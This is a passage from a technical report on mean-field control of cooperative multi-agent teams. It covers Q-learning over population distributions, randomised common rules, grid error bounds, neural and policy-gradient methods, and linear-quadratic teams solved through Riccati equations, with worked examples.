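When all three devices are off, the team would do better with one of them on, but a deterministic rule can't single one out. If each device instead stays off on command with probability 0.75 and otherwise runs freely, the expected cost from that position drops from 2.93 to 2.84, even if the team randomises only this once.

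### The infinite-population model

As the number of agents grows, the random differences average out. Without common noise, the next distribution in the infinite-population model is simply

$$m'(y) = \sum_x m(x)\,p_{xy}.$$

If a third of an infinite population of devices is off and the others receive the command to switch off, the share that is off at the next step is exactly 1/3 × 0.25 + 2/3 × 0.875 = 2/3. In a finite team, this share has the same average but varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.21 for three devices, 0.021 for 300 and 0.0021 for 30,000.

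The Bellman equation then needs no expectation over the next distribution, because only one is possible. However, m is continuous, so storing the values in a table requires a grid. Under smoothness conditions, Arabneydi and Aghdam prove that a grid with r levels adds an error of at most a constant divided by r. If r is at least √n, the grid error therefore shrinks at least as fast as their 1/√n bound for replacing a finite team with an infinite one.

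Common noise makes the next distribution random again, even in the limit. In the same example, suppose a heatwave turns on every device that is running freely or has failed to obey a command. The share of devices that are off at the next step is then 0.53 if there is a heatwave and 0.67 if there isn't, however many devices there are. The Bellman equation must therefore average over the common noise.

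### How large the table becomes

With n agents, k states and m actions, there are

$$\binom{n+k-1}{k-1}\ \text{distributions and}\ m^k\ \text{deterministic rules.}$$

For 100 agents, each with two states and two actions, there are 101 possible distributions of agents over the states and 4 rules for choosing an action from a state, so a Q-learning table needs 404 entries. A table for all joint states and joint actions would need 2^200 entries, about 10^60.

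With five states instead of two, there are 4,598,126 distributions and 32 rules, so the table has about 147 million entries. It still fits in an ordinary computer's memory, but a learner has to try every entry many times. With ten states, the table has about 4 × 10^15 entries and is too large to use.

The table grows much faster with the number of states per agent than with the number of agents. Starting from 100 agents with five states each, doubling the number of agents multiplies the table's size by about 15, while doubling the number of states multiplies it by about 30 million. Arabneydi and Aghdam therefore describe the method as tractable only for small state spaces, unless the problem has extra structure such as linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

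### A service company with 200 users

Arabneydi and Aghdam apply the method to a company with 200 users, each of whom either has a request waiting or doesn't. A user without a request makes one with probability 0.8 per step. The company assigns each user one of three options:

- A flat rate, under which the company serves a waiting request with probability 0.1 per step.
- A 20% discount for users who agree to delay. New requests become much rarer (probability 0.12), but the company serves waiting ones with probability only 0.05. The company counts the discount as a 20% higher cost.
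- Service bought from another company, which serves a waiting request with probability 0.2. The price for a waiting user rises with the share of users who are waiting.

The company also runs a server with six possible capacities, from 0.3 to 0.8. Larger capacities cost more, changing the capacity costs money, and a change fails 5% of the time. The team pays 15 times the squared difference between the capacity and the share of users with requests. The discount factor is 0.8.

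The server is a group of one with its own state, so the coordinator sees one of 201 possible shares and one of 6 capacities, which gives 1,206 combinations. It then chooses one of 9 rules for the users and one of 6 capacities, so the table has 65,124 entries. With full sharing, there would be about 10^61 joint states.

Simple policies show why the options matter (the author's own calculation). If everyone stays on the flat rate, the share of users with requests settles around 0.89, above the largest capacity, and the cost with that capacity is about 0.97 per step. Offering the discount to users without requests and buying outside service for the rest lowers the share to about 0.375 and, with a capacity of 0.4, costs about 0.77 per step. The optimal strategy can do better by changing the options and the capacity as the share fluctuates. Arabneydi and Aghdam also computed a strategy for users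 who don't observe the share, and its cost approached the optimum as the number of users grew.

### What the reduction requires

The agents must be interchangeable in their dynamics. If one of two devices is broken and can never switch on, knowing only that one device is on does not tell the coordinator whether the other could switch on too. If the agents fall into a few kinds, the coordinator can track a distribution and choose a rule for each kind. The cost function can treat agents differently even within a kind, as long as their initial states are exchangeable. The coordinator then averages the cost over all arrangements that fit the distribution, although Arabneydi and Aghdam note that computing this average can take time that grows exponentially with the number of agents.

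Agents must affect each other only through the distribution of their states. Suppose four agents stand in a ring and each turns on if both its neighbours are on. The arrangements on-on-off-off and on-off-on-off have the same distribution, but only the second has an agent that is off between two that are on. Braun and colleagues point out that agents in a network must therefore have identical dynamics and must each be connected to all the others in the same way.

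The binomial law requires noise that is independent across devices, but the Bellman equation does not. If two devices each switch off with probability 1/2, independent noise gives zero, one or two switches with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If a shared power cut switches off both devices or neither, the probabilities are 1/2, 0 and 1/2. Only the transition probabilities have to change, and the distribution is still a sufficient state because the power cut affects both devices alike. If power cuts hit only device 1, the distribution is no longer sufficient. For the distribution to be sufficient, the noise must also be independent over time. In a heatwave that lasts several days, tomorrow's noise depends on today's weather, so the coordinator has to include the weather in the state.

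Finally, the agents must observe the distribution exactly. If they receive a noisy measurement, the coordinator has to track a probability for each possible distribution, as *Team Optimal Control of Coupled Subsystems with Mean-Field Sharing* shows. For a hundred on-off devices, the state is then a list of 101 probabilities instead of a single number with 101 possible values, so an exact table is impossible.

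### The price of a common rule

Solving the Bellman equation gives the best symmetric policy, which may not be the team optimum. Arabneydi and Aghdam call such policies "fair", because exchanging two agents of the same kind exchanges their actions. They argue that fairness is often a requirement in its own right: users may revolt against a grid that discriminates between them, and spreading the load evenly makes servers last longer. These reasons are good for a power company but weaker for a robot swarm, where an unequal division of work is acceptable.

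The loss from requiring every agent to use the same rule has no upper limit. Consider a one-move version of the splitting problem from *Team Optimal Control of Coupled Subsystems with Mean-Field Sharing*. There are as many states as agents, each agent starts in a random state, and the team incurs a penalty K unless every state ends up with exactly one agent. Giving each agent its own rule reduces the penalty to zero. With two agents, the best common rule has an expected penalty of K/2 if it is deterministic and K/4 if it can be randomised (calculated for this report). Both values grow without limit as K increases.

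Braun and colleagues prove that, for a finite team of identical agents, the distribution is a sufficient state even for the full-sharing optimum, so using it as a summary does not cause this loss. In their version, the planner decides how many agents in each state take each action. When both agents in the splitting example are in state 0, it can order one to stay and the other to leave.

The table for this planner is larger but still manageable. A hundred agents with two states and two actions need 176,851 entries, compared with 404 for common deterministic rules (again the author's own count). So a designer who can simulate such a team could compute the full-sharing optimum and measure exactly how much worse the common rule performs. However, as the three-machine example showed, distribution sharing may not be enough to carry out the planner's orders.

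## Learning when every agent sees the population distribution

A team that doesn't know its transition probabilities can use Q-learning to estimate the solution of the coordinator's Bellman equation from the costs and distributions it observes.

### Q-learning over distributions and rules

Arabneydi and colleagues give the procedure for a finite team of n agents. The table has one entry Q(d, γ) for each pair of a distribution d that n agents can form and a deterministic local rule γ.

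1. Set every entry to 0 and the learning rate α of every pair (d, γ) to 1.
2. With the team at distribution d, choose a rule γ. Every agent applies it to its own state.
3. Observe the average cost c of the step and the next distribution d′.
4. Update the entry for (d, γ), and no other, by the usual Q-learning formula: move it by a fraction α toward the new estimate $c + \beta \min_{\gamma'} Q(d',\gamma')$.
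5. Lower the learning rate of that pair and return to step 2.

After training, the team follows the *greedy* policy, which uses the rule with the smallest entry at each distribution.

The three-device electricity example shows why one observation per pair isn't enough. Suppose one device is off, the rule is "if on, switch off; if off, run freely", and the entries for the best rules are already correct. The step costs 0.352. If two devices are off next, the new estimate is 0.352 + 0.9 × 2.41 = 2.52. It is 2.99 if all three are off and 3.77 if none are. The correct entry, 2.67, is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. (The numbers in this example and the splitting example are the author's own.)

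The learning rates have to average out this noise without freezing the table too early. For each pair, with α_k the rate at its kth update, the conditions are

$$\sum_k \alpha_k = \infty, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k^2 < \infty.$$

Setting α_k = 1/k satisfies both conditions and makes the entry a plain average of all its estimates so far. A constant rate of 0.1 violates the second condition, so the entry keeps fluctuating. A rate of 1/k² violates the first condition, so the initial estimate, which relied on a table of zeros, always keeps at least half of the total weight.

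Arabneydi and colleagues prove that if the learner visits every pair infinitely often, the table converges to the true values with probability one. The cost of the greedy policy then converges to that of the best deterministic common policy. The proof is the same as for a single agent. If two tables differ by at most e in every entry, their smallest entries at any next distribution also differ by at most e, so applying the Bellman equation to both leaves a difference of at most βe. Because of this property, called contraction, applying the equation repeatedly brings any table closer to the true one. Q-learning approximates these updates with noisy samples, moving an entry a fraction α of the way each time. The learner must keep visiting every pair because an error in one entry can spread to others through the minimum.

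The agents can run this procedure without a central computer if they all receive d and c and draw exploratory rules from the same random seed, because they then keep identical tables. If the agents explore separately, the procedure fails because the team no longer follows one rule γ.

### Convergence to the wrong cost

The theorem covers deterministic rules only. That restriction is expensive in the two-agent splitting example, where the team pays 0.5 per step whenever the agents are in the same state. There are three distributions and four deterministic rules, so the table has 12 entries. With β = 0.9, it converges to these values:

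| Distribution | Both go to 0 | Both go to 1 | Stay | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in state 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One in each state | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both in state 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every entry in the table is correct. The middle row shows that the cost can be zero when the agents are apart, but no deterministic rule can separate them, because two agents in the same state always make the same move. They therefore incur a cost of 0.5 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If each agent tosses its own coin to choose its move, the total is 0.909. With deterministic rules, a plot of cost against training time would level off at 5, just as it would if 5 were the optimum.

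Exploring with an occasional random rule, as learners commonly do, doesn't separate the two agents, because both receive the same rule and still move together. Carmona and Laurière point out that this is common randomisation. The agents have to randomise independently of each other to separate.

The example also shows how easily the condition on visits can fail. In a single long run that starts with both agents in state 0, the team never reaches the middle row. If the agents start in different states, the team never visits that row again after exploration first sends both agents to state 0. The learner therefore needs a simulator that can restart the team at any distribution.

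A larger team has the same problem. If an infinite population starts in state 0, deterministic rules keep all the agents in the same state, for a total cost of 5, while independent coin tosses split them evenly after one step, for a total cost of 0.5. Random transitions reduce the disadvantage of deterministic rules because they separate agents that receive the same command. This is why randomising helped only slightly in the electricity example.

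### Letting the rules randomise

The simplest fix is to allow action probabilities that are multiples of 1/q. There are still finitely many rules, so the convergence argument applies unchanged. In the splitting example, a rule then consists of two numbers, the probability of going to state 1 from each state.

| Allowed probabilities | Rules | Table entries | Lowest total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 4 | 12 | 5.000 |
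| 0, 1/2, 1 | 9 | 27 | 0.909 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 16 | 48 | 1.000 |
| 0, 0.1, …, 1 | 121 | 363 | 0.909 |

The third row has more rules than the second but a higher cost, because it leaves out the optimal probability of 1/2. Refining a grid is sure to help only if the new grid keeps all the old points.

With k states and m actions per agent, the number of rules is

$$\binom{q+m-1}{m-1}^{k}.$$

For 100 devices with two states and three actions, allowing action probabilities in steps of 0.1 raises the number of rules from 9 to 4,356 and the number of table entries from 909 to 439,956. With four states per device, the number of rules would rise from 81 to about 19 million. Arabneydi and colleagues suggest using a rule with adjustable weights instead, in which the probability of action u in state x is proportional to exp(−θ(x, u)). Because the weights θ vary continuously, a table can no longer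 list every rule.

### Putting a grid on the distributions

Tabular Q-learning needs a grid of distributions when the population is infinite or when a finite team's full table would be too large. Carmona and Laurière analyse Q-learning with a simulator of the infinite population. The learner submits a distribution and a rule, and the simulator returns the cost and the next distribution, which the algorithm rounds to the nearest grid point. Their analysis allows common noise but doesn't cover learning from the distributions of a finite team.

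Let $h_d$ be the largest distance from any distribution to the grid, and $h_\gamma$ the same for action probabilities. Suppose a small change in the distribution or the rule changes the cost by at most $L_c$ times as much, and the next distribution by at most $L_F$ times as much on average. Let $L_V$ be the corresponding constant for the optimal value function. After enough updates, with high probability, every estimate is within

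$$\varepsilon + \left(\frac{\beta L_V}{1-\beta} + L_c + \beta L_V L_F\right)h_d + \frac{L_c+\beta L_V L_F}{1-\beta}\,h_\gamma$$

of the true infinite-population value. More training reduces only ε. The other two terms are the discretisation error.

Carmona and Laurière show that $L_V = L_c/(1-\beta L_F)$ is a valid choice if $\beta L_F < 1$. With $L_c = L_F = 1$, both grid coefficients simplify to 1/(1 − β)² (this report's simplification). The coefficients are 100 for β = 0.9 and about 1.8 for β = 0.25, so the same guarantee requires a much finer grid when the discount factor is near 1.

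An error in the values can also cause a larger loss in the policy. If every estimate is within e of the truth, the greedy rule can lose up to 2e at each step compared with the best rule, for a discounted total of at most 2e/(1 − β). For β = 0.9, this bound is 20e.

The bound on training time depends on the covering time T, the number of updates within which the learner is certain to visit every pair, whenever one starts counting. The learning rate after v visits to a pair is 1/(1 + v)^κ, with κ between 1/2 and 1. Let M be the number of table entries, V an upper bound on the values (at least 1), and δ the allowed probability of failure. The sufficient number of updates is then of order

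$$\left(\frac{T^{1+3\kappa}V^2\ln\frac{MV}{\delta(1-\beta)\varepsilon}}{(1-\beta)^2\varepsilon^2}\right)^{1/\kappa} + \left(\frac{T}{1-\beta}\ln\frac{V}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\kappa)}.$$

The bound grows most slowly in T, at about T^4.3, when κ ≈ 0.77. If the simulator lets the learner cycle through the table, T equals the number of entries, and doubling the table's size multiplies the bound by about 20. The bound covers the worst case, and typical runs may need far fewer updates.

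The table also grows quickly. With four states and two actions per agent, halving both grid distances multiplies the number of entries by about 128. If the rules are deterministic, the factor is only 8 and the term with $h_\gamma$ disappears. But the algorithm then approximates only the best deterministic rule, whose cost in the splitting example with an infinite population is 5 instead of 0.5.

### The cybersecurity experiment

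Carmona and Laurière test the method on a large population of computers. Each computer is either defended or undefended and either infected or healthy, which gives four states. For each state, the planner decides whether computers should keep or change their protection. Protection costs 0.3 per unit of time and an infection costs 0.5. Hackers and infected computers can both cause new infections.

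The grid divides the population into thirtieths, which gives 5,456 distributions and, with 16 deterministic rules, a table of 87,296 entries. Carmona and Laurière train the table in three ways. The first updates every entry using exact expectations and serves as a benchmark. The second picks one rule for each distribution, usually the one with the highest current value, and updates that entry from a single sample. The third follows simulated trajectories. All three produce policies that steer the population toward the same stable distribution, with and without common noise in the attack intensity. The results don't match the reference solution exactly, which Carmona and Laurière attribute to the grid.

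The experiment tests an easy decision. If I is the infected share of the population, the published parameters give defended computers an infection rate of 0.24 + 0.4I and undefended ones only 0.18 + 0.3I. Defended computers recover faster, at a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.4, but by the author's calculation the infected share still settles at 46% if everyone is defended and 44% if no one is. The benefit of faster recovery is far smaller than the cost of protection, so the best rule is to remove protection whatever the distribution. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can find a good fixed rule, but not that it learns to respond to the distribution. The discount factor of 0.25 per step also gives costs five steps ahead a weight of only 0.001.

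Rounding can stop the simulated population from moving. Suppose all computers are undefended and 30% are infected. In one time step of 0.2, the infected share should rise by about 0.014, toward an eventual 44%. That is less than half a grid step, so rounding to the nearest point returns the population to 30% every time (again the author's own calculation). The planner still finds the right rule in this problem, but the same effect could lead to a bad policy where the decision depends on slow changes.

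Carmona and Laurière also use DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard method that trains one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate their long-run cost. DDPG works directly with continuous distributions, so it needs no grid. After 500 training episodes, its trajectories are closer to the reference than the table's. However, DDPG used a time step half as long and could choose intermediate levels of action, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

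### Interpolating between grid points

An earlier method, from *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL* (Gu, Guo and colleagues, 2020), avoids the rounding problem. It also learns from the infinite population, but without common noise. It first explores and records, for each grid pair, the average cost and next distribution observed within a distance ε of that pair. It then applies the Bellman equation repeatedly to these records. If a next distribution falls between grid points, its value is a weighted average of nearby entries, so even a very small shift in that distribution changes the estimate.

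Because the infinite population then moves deterministically, one visit near each pair is enough, and the learner has no noise to average out.

Gu and colleagues state that the error is proportional to ε, but their printed bound doesn't establish this. One term multiplies ε by the rate at which the interpolation weights change between points. The weights must fall to zero within a distance ε, so as ε decreases, their rate of change grows at least as fast as 1/ε and the product doesn't shrink.

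A different argument, the author's own, rescues the conclusion. Let e be the largest error at a grid point, compared with the exact solution for the same grid of rules, and let $L_Q$ be the smoothness constant of that solution. The recorded costs are wrong by at most $L_c\varepsilon$, interpolation adds at most $L_Q\varepsilon$, and the error in the recorded next distribution adds at most $L_QL_F\varepsilon$. So

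$$e \le L_c\varepsilon + \beta\,(e + L_Q\varepsilon + L_QL_F\varepsilon), \qquad e \le \frac{L_c+\beta L_Q(1+L_F)}{1-\beta}\,\varepsilon.$$

Restricting the rules to a grid adds another error proportional to ε, which Gu and colleagues bound correctly.

The conditions are strict. For β = 0.9, they allow an agent's transition probabilities to change by at most about 5.6 percentage points when the whole population moves from one state to another. The exploration result also requires that the team can steer the population from any distribution to any other. The electricity example violates this condition because, in an infinite population, no command can raise the share of devices that are off above 87.5% at the next step. A simulator that can start from any distribution removes this problem.

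The bound on exploration time doesn't depend on the number of agents, but it can still be very large. With two states, two actions, probabilities in steps of 0.1 and 11 grid points for the distribution, there are 121 rules and 1,331 distribution-rule pairs. If two steps are enough to reach any distribution, the formula gives about 300 million steps of purely random exploration for 95% confidence (author's calculation).

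Gu and colleagues also prove that, in a team of n agents, a policy learned for the infinite population falls short of the best common policy by at most an amount proportional to 1/√n. The proof requires policies that respond smoothly to the distribution. In their simulations of traffic congestion on a network, the method outperformed existing multi-agent algorithms in large teams, for instance those with more than 50 agents.

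### Neural networks that choose the rule

Subramanian and colleagues keep the finite team and replace the table with neural networks. At each step, a network receives the distribution and outputs the parameters of a randomised rule. Those parameters are the coordinator's action, so any standard algorithm for continuous actions can train the network. All agents must receive the same parameters, and each then draws its action independently.

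The training data come from a simulated team of 100 agents, built from 100 copies of a one-agent model. Each copy takes its agent's state and action and the current distribution as input, and the copies' outputs together give the next distribution and the average reward. Training therefore includes the randomness of a finite team, unlike in the two infinite-population methods above.

Subramanian and colleagues compare three deep learning algorithms. TRPO and PPO both improve a policy in small, limited steps, and NAFDQN is a version of Q-learning for continuous actions. They first test the algorithms on the electricity problem with 100 devices, over 25 independent runs of up to 200,000 steps. This problem is small enough that they could also solve the Bellman equation, and they report that all three algorithms came close to the optimal value.

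The second test concerns malware. Each agent has an infection level between 0 and 1, which rises at random until the agent resets it to zero, at a penalty of 0.5. High levels are penalized more when the population average is high. With the level divided into 11 bins, 100 agents can form about 5 × 10^13 distributions, too many for a table. Subramanian and colleagues ran each algorithm 15 times for up to 300,000 steps. They had no optimal value for comparison, so the curves can show that training has settled, but not how far the result is from the best common policy.

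The electricity policies trained with TRPO and PPO on 100 devices also performed reasonably well in teams of up to 1,000 without further training, compared with the optimal solution for each size. This suggests that a designer can train on a small team and deploy on a larger one if the best rule changes little with team size. The evidence comes from one problem with two states per agent.

Carmona and Laurière's second experiment has 11 positions in a row. Agents move left, move right or stay, and the population has to match a target distribution while each move is penalised. There is no independent noise, so agents in the same position can separate only by randomising their moves. Even with probabilities restricted to steps of 0.1, there would be about 10^20 possible rules. DDPG, trained for 3,000 episodes on the infinite population, brought the distribution very close to the target without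 common noise. The match was slightly worse when common noise occasionally shifted everyone by one position.

These results have no guarantee like the one for the table. Even if training succeeds completely, it can only find the best rule the network can represent. Carmona and Laurière note that convergence of deep learning in this setting is still an open research area.

### Improving the rule by its gradient

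Another approach adjusts the probabilities in the rule directly, without a Q-function. In a single-agent problem, the REINFORCE algorithm simulates trajectories and raises the probability of actions that led to high rewards. Meunier, Pham and Reisinger (2026), in *Model-free policy gradient for discrete-time mean-field control*, explain that this fails for a population because it doesn't account for how changing the common rule changes the distribution, which in turn affects every agent's rewards and transitions.

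Their algorithm, MF-REINFORCE, measures the missing effects by experiment. The simulator moves the infinite population normally but gives one additional agent a slightly false distribution, made by adding random noise of size ε to the logarithms of the fractions. The change in that agent's rewards shows how sensitive they are to the distribution. The algorithm separately estimates how the rule affects the distribution and combines the two estimates. The method needs a simulator that accepts invented distributions, because agents in a real team respond to the actual distribution and so can't supply this data.

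Reducing the noise level ε lowers the bias of the estimated gradient proportionally, but the bound on its variance can grow like ε^−(2T+4) for a problem with T steps. For T = 2, halving ε can multiply that bound by 256. The bias can also grow exponentially with T if transitions depend on the distribution. These results concern the accuracy of the gradient, but following an accurate gradient can still lead to a local optimum.

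Meunier and colleagues test the algorithm on a problem with two states and two time steps. An attempt to move succeeds with probability 0.5 from state 0 and 0.8 from state 1, and a penalty keeps the population near 60% in state 0 and 40% in state 1. The optimal rule is randomised. Agents stay with probability 0.20 in state 0 and 0.25 in state 1. From the starting distribution used for evaluation, with 80% in state 1, the best deterministic rule would leave 26% there after one step instead of the target 40% (the author's own calculation). Over five runs, the average error in the learned probability of staying in state 1 was 0.005 for ε = 0.2 and 0.054 for ε = 2. Larger values of ε gave faster progress at first but worse final policies.

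This case is favourable because the transitions don't depend on the distribution and the bias grows only linearly with time. Even so, the paper's formula and settings imply that learning two probabilities takes 8,000 samples per gradient, or 40 million over the 5,000 training episodes.

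## Learning linear-quadratic teams by policy gradient

Gradient methods can get stuck at a local optimum, and for most teams we can't compute the global optimum to check the result. Teams with linear dynamics and quadratic costs are an exception. Their continuous states can't be listed in a table, but two small equations give the optimal policy exactly, and gradient descent on the policy provably reaches it.

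### Agents coupled through a weighted average

Arabneydi and colleagues treat this case alongside their Q-learning procedure. Agent i's state $x^i$ and action $u^i$ are numbers or short vectors. A weight $\alpha^i$ sets how much the agent counts in the team's averages,

$$\bar x = \frac1n\sum_i \alpha^i x^i, \qquad \bar u = \frac1n\sum_i \alpha^i u^i,$$

and the squares of the weights average to 1. The state then moves according to

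$$x^i_{t+1} = A x^i_t + B u^i_t + \alpha^i\left(\bar A \bar x_t + \bar B \bar u_t\right) + w^i_t,$$

where $w^i_t$ is noise. The team's cost for one time step is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\left[(x^i)^\top Q x^i + (u^i)^\top R u^i\right] + \bar x^\top \bar Q \bar x + \bar u^\top \bar R \bar u.$$

If the states are single numbers, $x^\top Q x$ is $Qx^2$. The first two terms penalise each agent's own state and action, and the last two penalise the averages. Agents affect each other only through $\bar x$ and $\bar u$, so distribution sharing is simpler here. Each agent observes its own state and $\bar x$, and doesn't need the rest of the distribution.

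### Splitting the team into deviations and an average

The solution rests on a change of variables. Define each agent's deviation from the average as

$$\Delta x^i = x^i - \alpha^i\bar x, \qquad \Delta u^i = u^i - \alpha^i \bar u.$$

The scaling of the weights makes the weighted average of the deviations always zero, so the cross terms in the squared cost cancel. For example, two agents with weight 1 and states 3 and 1 have an average of 2 and deviations of 1 and −1. Their mean squared state is (9 + 1)/2 = 5, which equals the squared average, 4, plus the mean squared deviation, 1.

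The dynamics separate in the same way:

$$\Delta x^i_{t+1} = A\,\Delta x^i_t + B\,\Delta u^i_t + \Delta w^i_t, \qquad \bar x_{t+1} = (A+\bar A)\,\bar x_t + (B+\bar B)\,\bar u_t + \bar w_t.$$

The team now faces n identical problems for the deviations, with cost weights Q and R, and one problem for the average, with weights $Q+\bar Q$ and $R+\bar R$. Each is an ordinary single-controller problem, and its solution is a linear rule. The multiplier in such a rule is called a *gain*. With gain θ for the deviations and $\bar\theta$ for the average, agent i's action is

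$$u^i = \theta\,(x^i - \alpha^i\bar x) + \alpha^i\,\bar\theta\,\bar x.$$

No agent needs to know another agent's state for this. Knowing more wouldn't help, because the total cost is a sum of separate costs and each is already minimized. Sharing the average therefore reaches the full-sharing optimum for every team size, even when agents may follow individual rules. In the two-agent splitting example, agents with a common rule fell short of that optimum because being in different places lowered their cost. The assumptions here exclude such costs by requiring $Q$ and $Q+\bar Q$ to be nonnegative and $R$ and $R+\bar R$ to be positive.

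### Two Riccati equations

A *Riccati equation* is the Bellman equation of a linear-quadratic problem. The optimal value function is quadratic, so instead of a value for every state we only have to find one matrix P. For the deviations it solves

$$P = Q + \beta A^\top P A - \beta^2 A^\top P B\,(R + \beta B^\top P B)^{-1} B^\top P A,$$

and the gain is

$$\theta^* = -\beta\,(R + \beta B^\top P B)^{-1} B^\top P A.$$

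The equation for the average has the same form, with $A+\bar A$, $B+\bar B$, $Q+\bar Q$ and $R+\bar R$ in place of A, B, Q and R. The noise doesn't appear in either equation, so it affects the cost but not the best gains.

Each equation has the dimension of one agent's state, regardless of the number of agents. For a hundred agents whose states and actions are single numbers, solving the problem without this split would require finding a gain matrix with 10,000 entries, while the split leaves only two gains to find. If the agents interact through several differently weighted averages, the second equation grows with the number of averages but not with the number of agents.

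### Learning the gains from costs alone

A team that doesn't know any of the matrices can still try out gains and observe the resulting cost. Arabneydi and colleagues use the following procedure.

1. Start with some gains θ and $\bar\theta$.
2. Add a random perturbation of fixed size r to each gain. All agents use the same perturbed gains for T time steps, and the team records its cost.
3. Repeat step 2 for L trajectories, with new perturbations each time.
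4. Estimate the gradient by multiplying each trajectory's cost by its perturbation, averaging the products and rescaling.
5. Move both gains a small step against the estimated gradient and return to step 2.

For a gain that is a single number, each perturbation is either +r or −r. The estimate for θ then has the expected value

$$\frac{C(\theta+r) - C(\theta-r)}{2r},$$

where C is the expected cost over the T steps. This is the slope of the cost between two nearby gains.

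In this procedure, all agents switch to the perturbed gains together, so the recorded cost already includes the population's response. This avoids the difficulty that Meunier and colleagues had to solve for finite states, where the usual gradient estimate ignores how a new common rule changes the population. In continuous time, *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Mean-Field Control* (2026) derives a formula with one term for a typical agent and one for the population.

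### Why descent reaches the global optimum

The cost isn't convex in the gains when states have more than one component. In a small example constructed for this report, an agent's state is a pair (a, b), and the agent can set its next state to any linear function of the current one. One gain sends the state to (4b, 0) and another sends it to (0, 4a). Under either, the state is zero after two steps. The gain halfway between them sends the state to (2b, 2a), doubling its size at every step. With β = 0.9, the cost is finite for the first two gains and infinite for the one in between.

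Gradient descent works anyway because the cost has a different property, known as *gradient dominance* or the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition. For some constant ν > 0,

$$\nu\,\big(C(K) - C(K^*)\big) \le \|\nabla C(K)\|^2$$

for every admissible gain K, where K* is the optimal gain. If the gradient is zero, the cost must equal the optimum, so there are no false optima. Witsenhausen's problem fails this test even among linear rules: at the top of the hump between its two minima, the slope is zero but the cost isn't minimal.

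Carmona and Laurière prove the condition for both parts of the split problem. The reason goes back to the Bellman equation. Take any gain K, and ask how an agent should act if it could deviate for one step and then had to return to K. Let E be a matrix that measures how far K is from that best one-step action, with E = 0 if K already chooses it. In a linear-quadratic problem, the gap between K's cost and the optimum is at most a constant times $\|E\|^2$. The gradient is

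$$\nabla C(K) = 2E\,\Sigma,$$

where Σ is the discounted sum of the state's expected squares and products. If noise or random starting points push the state in every direction, Σ is invertible, and the gradient can vanish only when E does. A large cost gap therefore forces a large gradient. A small enough step then reduces the gap by at least a fixed fraction, and the number of updates needed grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy.

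Learning $\bar\theta$ can be hard when the average varies little. If each agent has independent noise of variance σ², the average of n agents receives noise of variance only σ²/n, so the total cost reveals less about $\bar\theta$ as the team grows. Carmona and Laurière's proof requires common noise or a suitable starting distribution so that the average keeps moving even in an infinite population.

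They also consider only gains that shrink the discounted state at every step, and they assume that every gain whose cost is close to or below that of the first stays a positive distance from the limit where this shrinking stops. This always holds when each agent's state is a single number, because the cost becomes infinite at the limit, but it has to be checked when the state has several numbers. The two good gains in the example above do not meet the shrinking condition, because they can quadruple the state's size before it falls to zero.

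Gradient dominance also depends on the information pattern. *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (2026) finds that it doesn't hold for a controller that observes only part of the state. The paper proves that its method reaches gains that keep the system stable, which is a weaker guarantee than optimality. When team members have private information, the best policy may not be linear. Nguyen (2026), in *Policy Improvement From Private Information For Decentralized LQG Teams*, restricts such a team to linear rules and derives the gradient analytically. Gradient descent improved the policies in the examples, but that doesn't show they are close to the team's optimum.

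### The ten-user smart grid

Arabneydi and colleagues test their procedure on ten electricity users. Each user's state is their energy consumption, which changes by their action plus noise, so A = B = 1 and the averages don't enter the dynamics. The cost weights are Q = R = 1 for each user and $\bar Q = 4$ for the weighted average, which represents energy bought from a utility. In this average, six users have weight √0.5, and the other four have weights √1.5, 1, √2 and √2.5. The objective is the long-run average cost, which corresponds to β = 1.

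The Riccati equation for the deviations reduces to P² = P + 1, so P ≈ 1.618 and

$$\theta^* = -\frac{P}{P+1} \approx -0.618.$$

For the average, the state weight is 1 + 4 = 5, so the equation becomes P² = 5P + 5, which gives P ≈ 5.854 and $\bar\theta^* \approx -0.854$. Each user should therefore remove about 62% of their own deviation at each step, while the team removes about 85% of the average. These targets were calculated for this report from the cost function displayed in the paper. The paper's parameter list also includes a weight $\bar R = 1$ on the average action, which that cost function lacks. Including it would change $\bar\theta^*$ to about −0.766.

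Each update used 100 trajectories of 10 steps, with perturbations of size 0.15 and a step size of 0.3. Arabneydi and colleagues report that the two gains came close to their optimal values after a few thousand updates. That amounts to several million time steps of the whole team.

The result confirms that the method can find a known answer, but the test is easy. When each gain is a single number, the cost is convex over all stable gains (by the author's calculation), so the experiment doesn't need gradient dominance. The average gain $\bar\theta$ also has little effect on the cost. If the users ignored the average and applied −0.618 to their own consumption, the long-run cost would rise by only 2.2%, assuming independent noise. An error in $\bar\theta$ would therefore be hard to see in a plot of costs, so it helps that Arabneydi and colleagues plotted the gains.

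Their theorem states that the learned policy's performance converges to the optimum with probability one as the updates continue. However, the printed procedure keeps the perturbation size fixed, which leaves a small bias. Costs rise more steeply on one side of the optimum than on the other, so the measured slope is zero at a slightly different point. With r = 0.15 and perfectly measured long-run costs, the gains would settle at −0.628 and −0.857 (again the author's calculation), adding only about 0.02% to the cost. The fixed step size and fixed number of trajectories also leave some random fluctuation. Exact convergence would require shrinking the perturbations and improving the gradient estimates as training goes on.

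### Training on an infinite or a finite population

Carmona and Laurière instead state their guarantee for a chosen accuracy. Given a target error and an allowed probability of failure, they derive how small the perturbations must be, how long each trajectory must run and how many trajectories each update needs. If these conditions hold, the learned gains miss the target with at most the allowed probability. The number of updates is small, but the number of trajectories per update grows polynomially as the target error shrinks.

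They prove this for two kinds of simulator. One simulates a single typical agent together with the exact average of an infinite population. The other simulates N agents and uses their actual average, which is more realistic but noisier. For the same gains, the expected costs in the two settings differ by at most a constant divided by N. This bound shrinks faster than the 1/√N bounds for general teams because the random error in an average of N agents is typically of size 1/√N, and a quadratic cost depends on the square of that error.

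Their first experiment uses one number per agent, a discount factor of 0.9, and equal amounts of independent and common noise. All the coefficients A, $\bar A$, B, $\bar B$, Q, $\bar Q$, R and $\bar R$ are 0.5. The optimal gains have sizes of about 0.215 for deviations and 0.588 for the average (calculated for this report). In this set-up, the cost for N agents is

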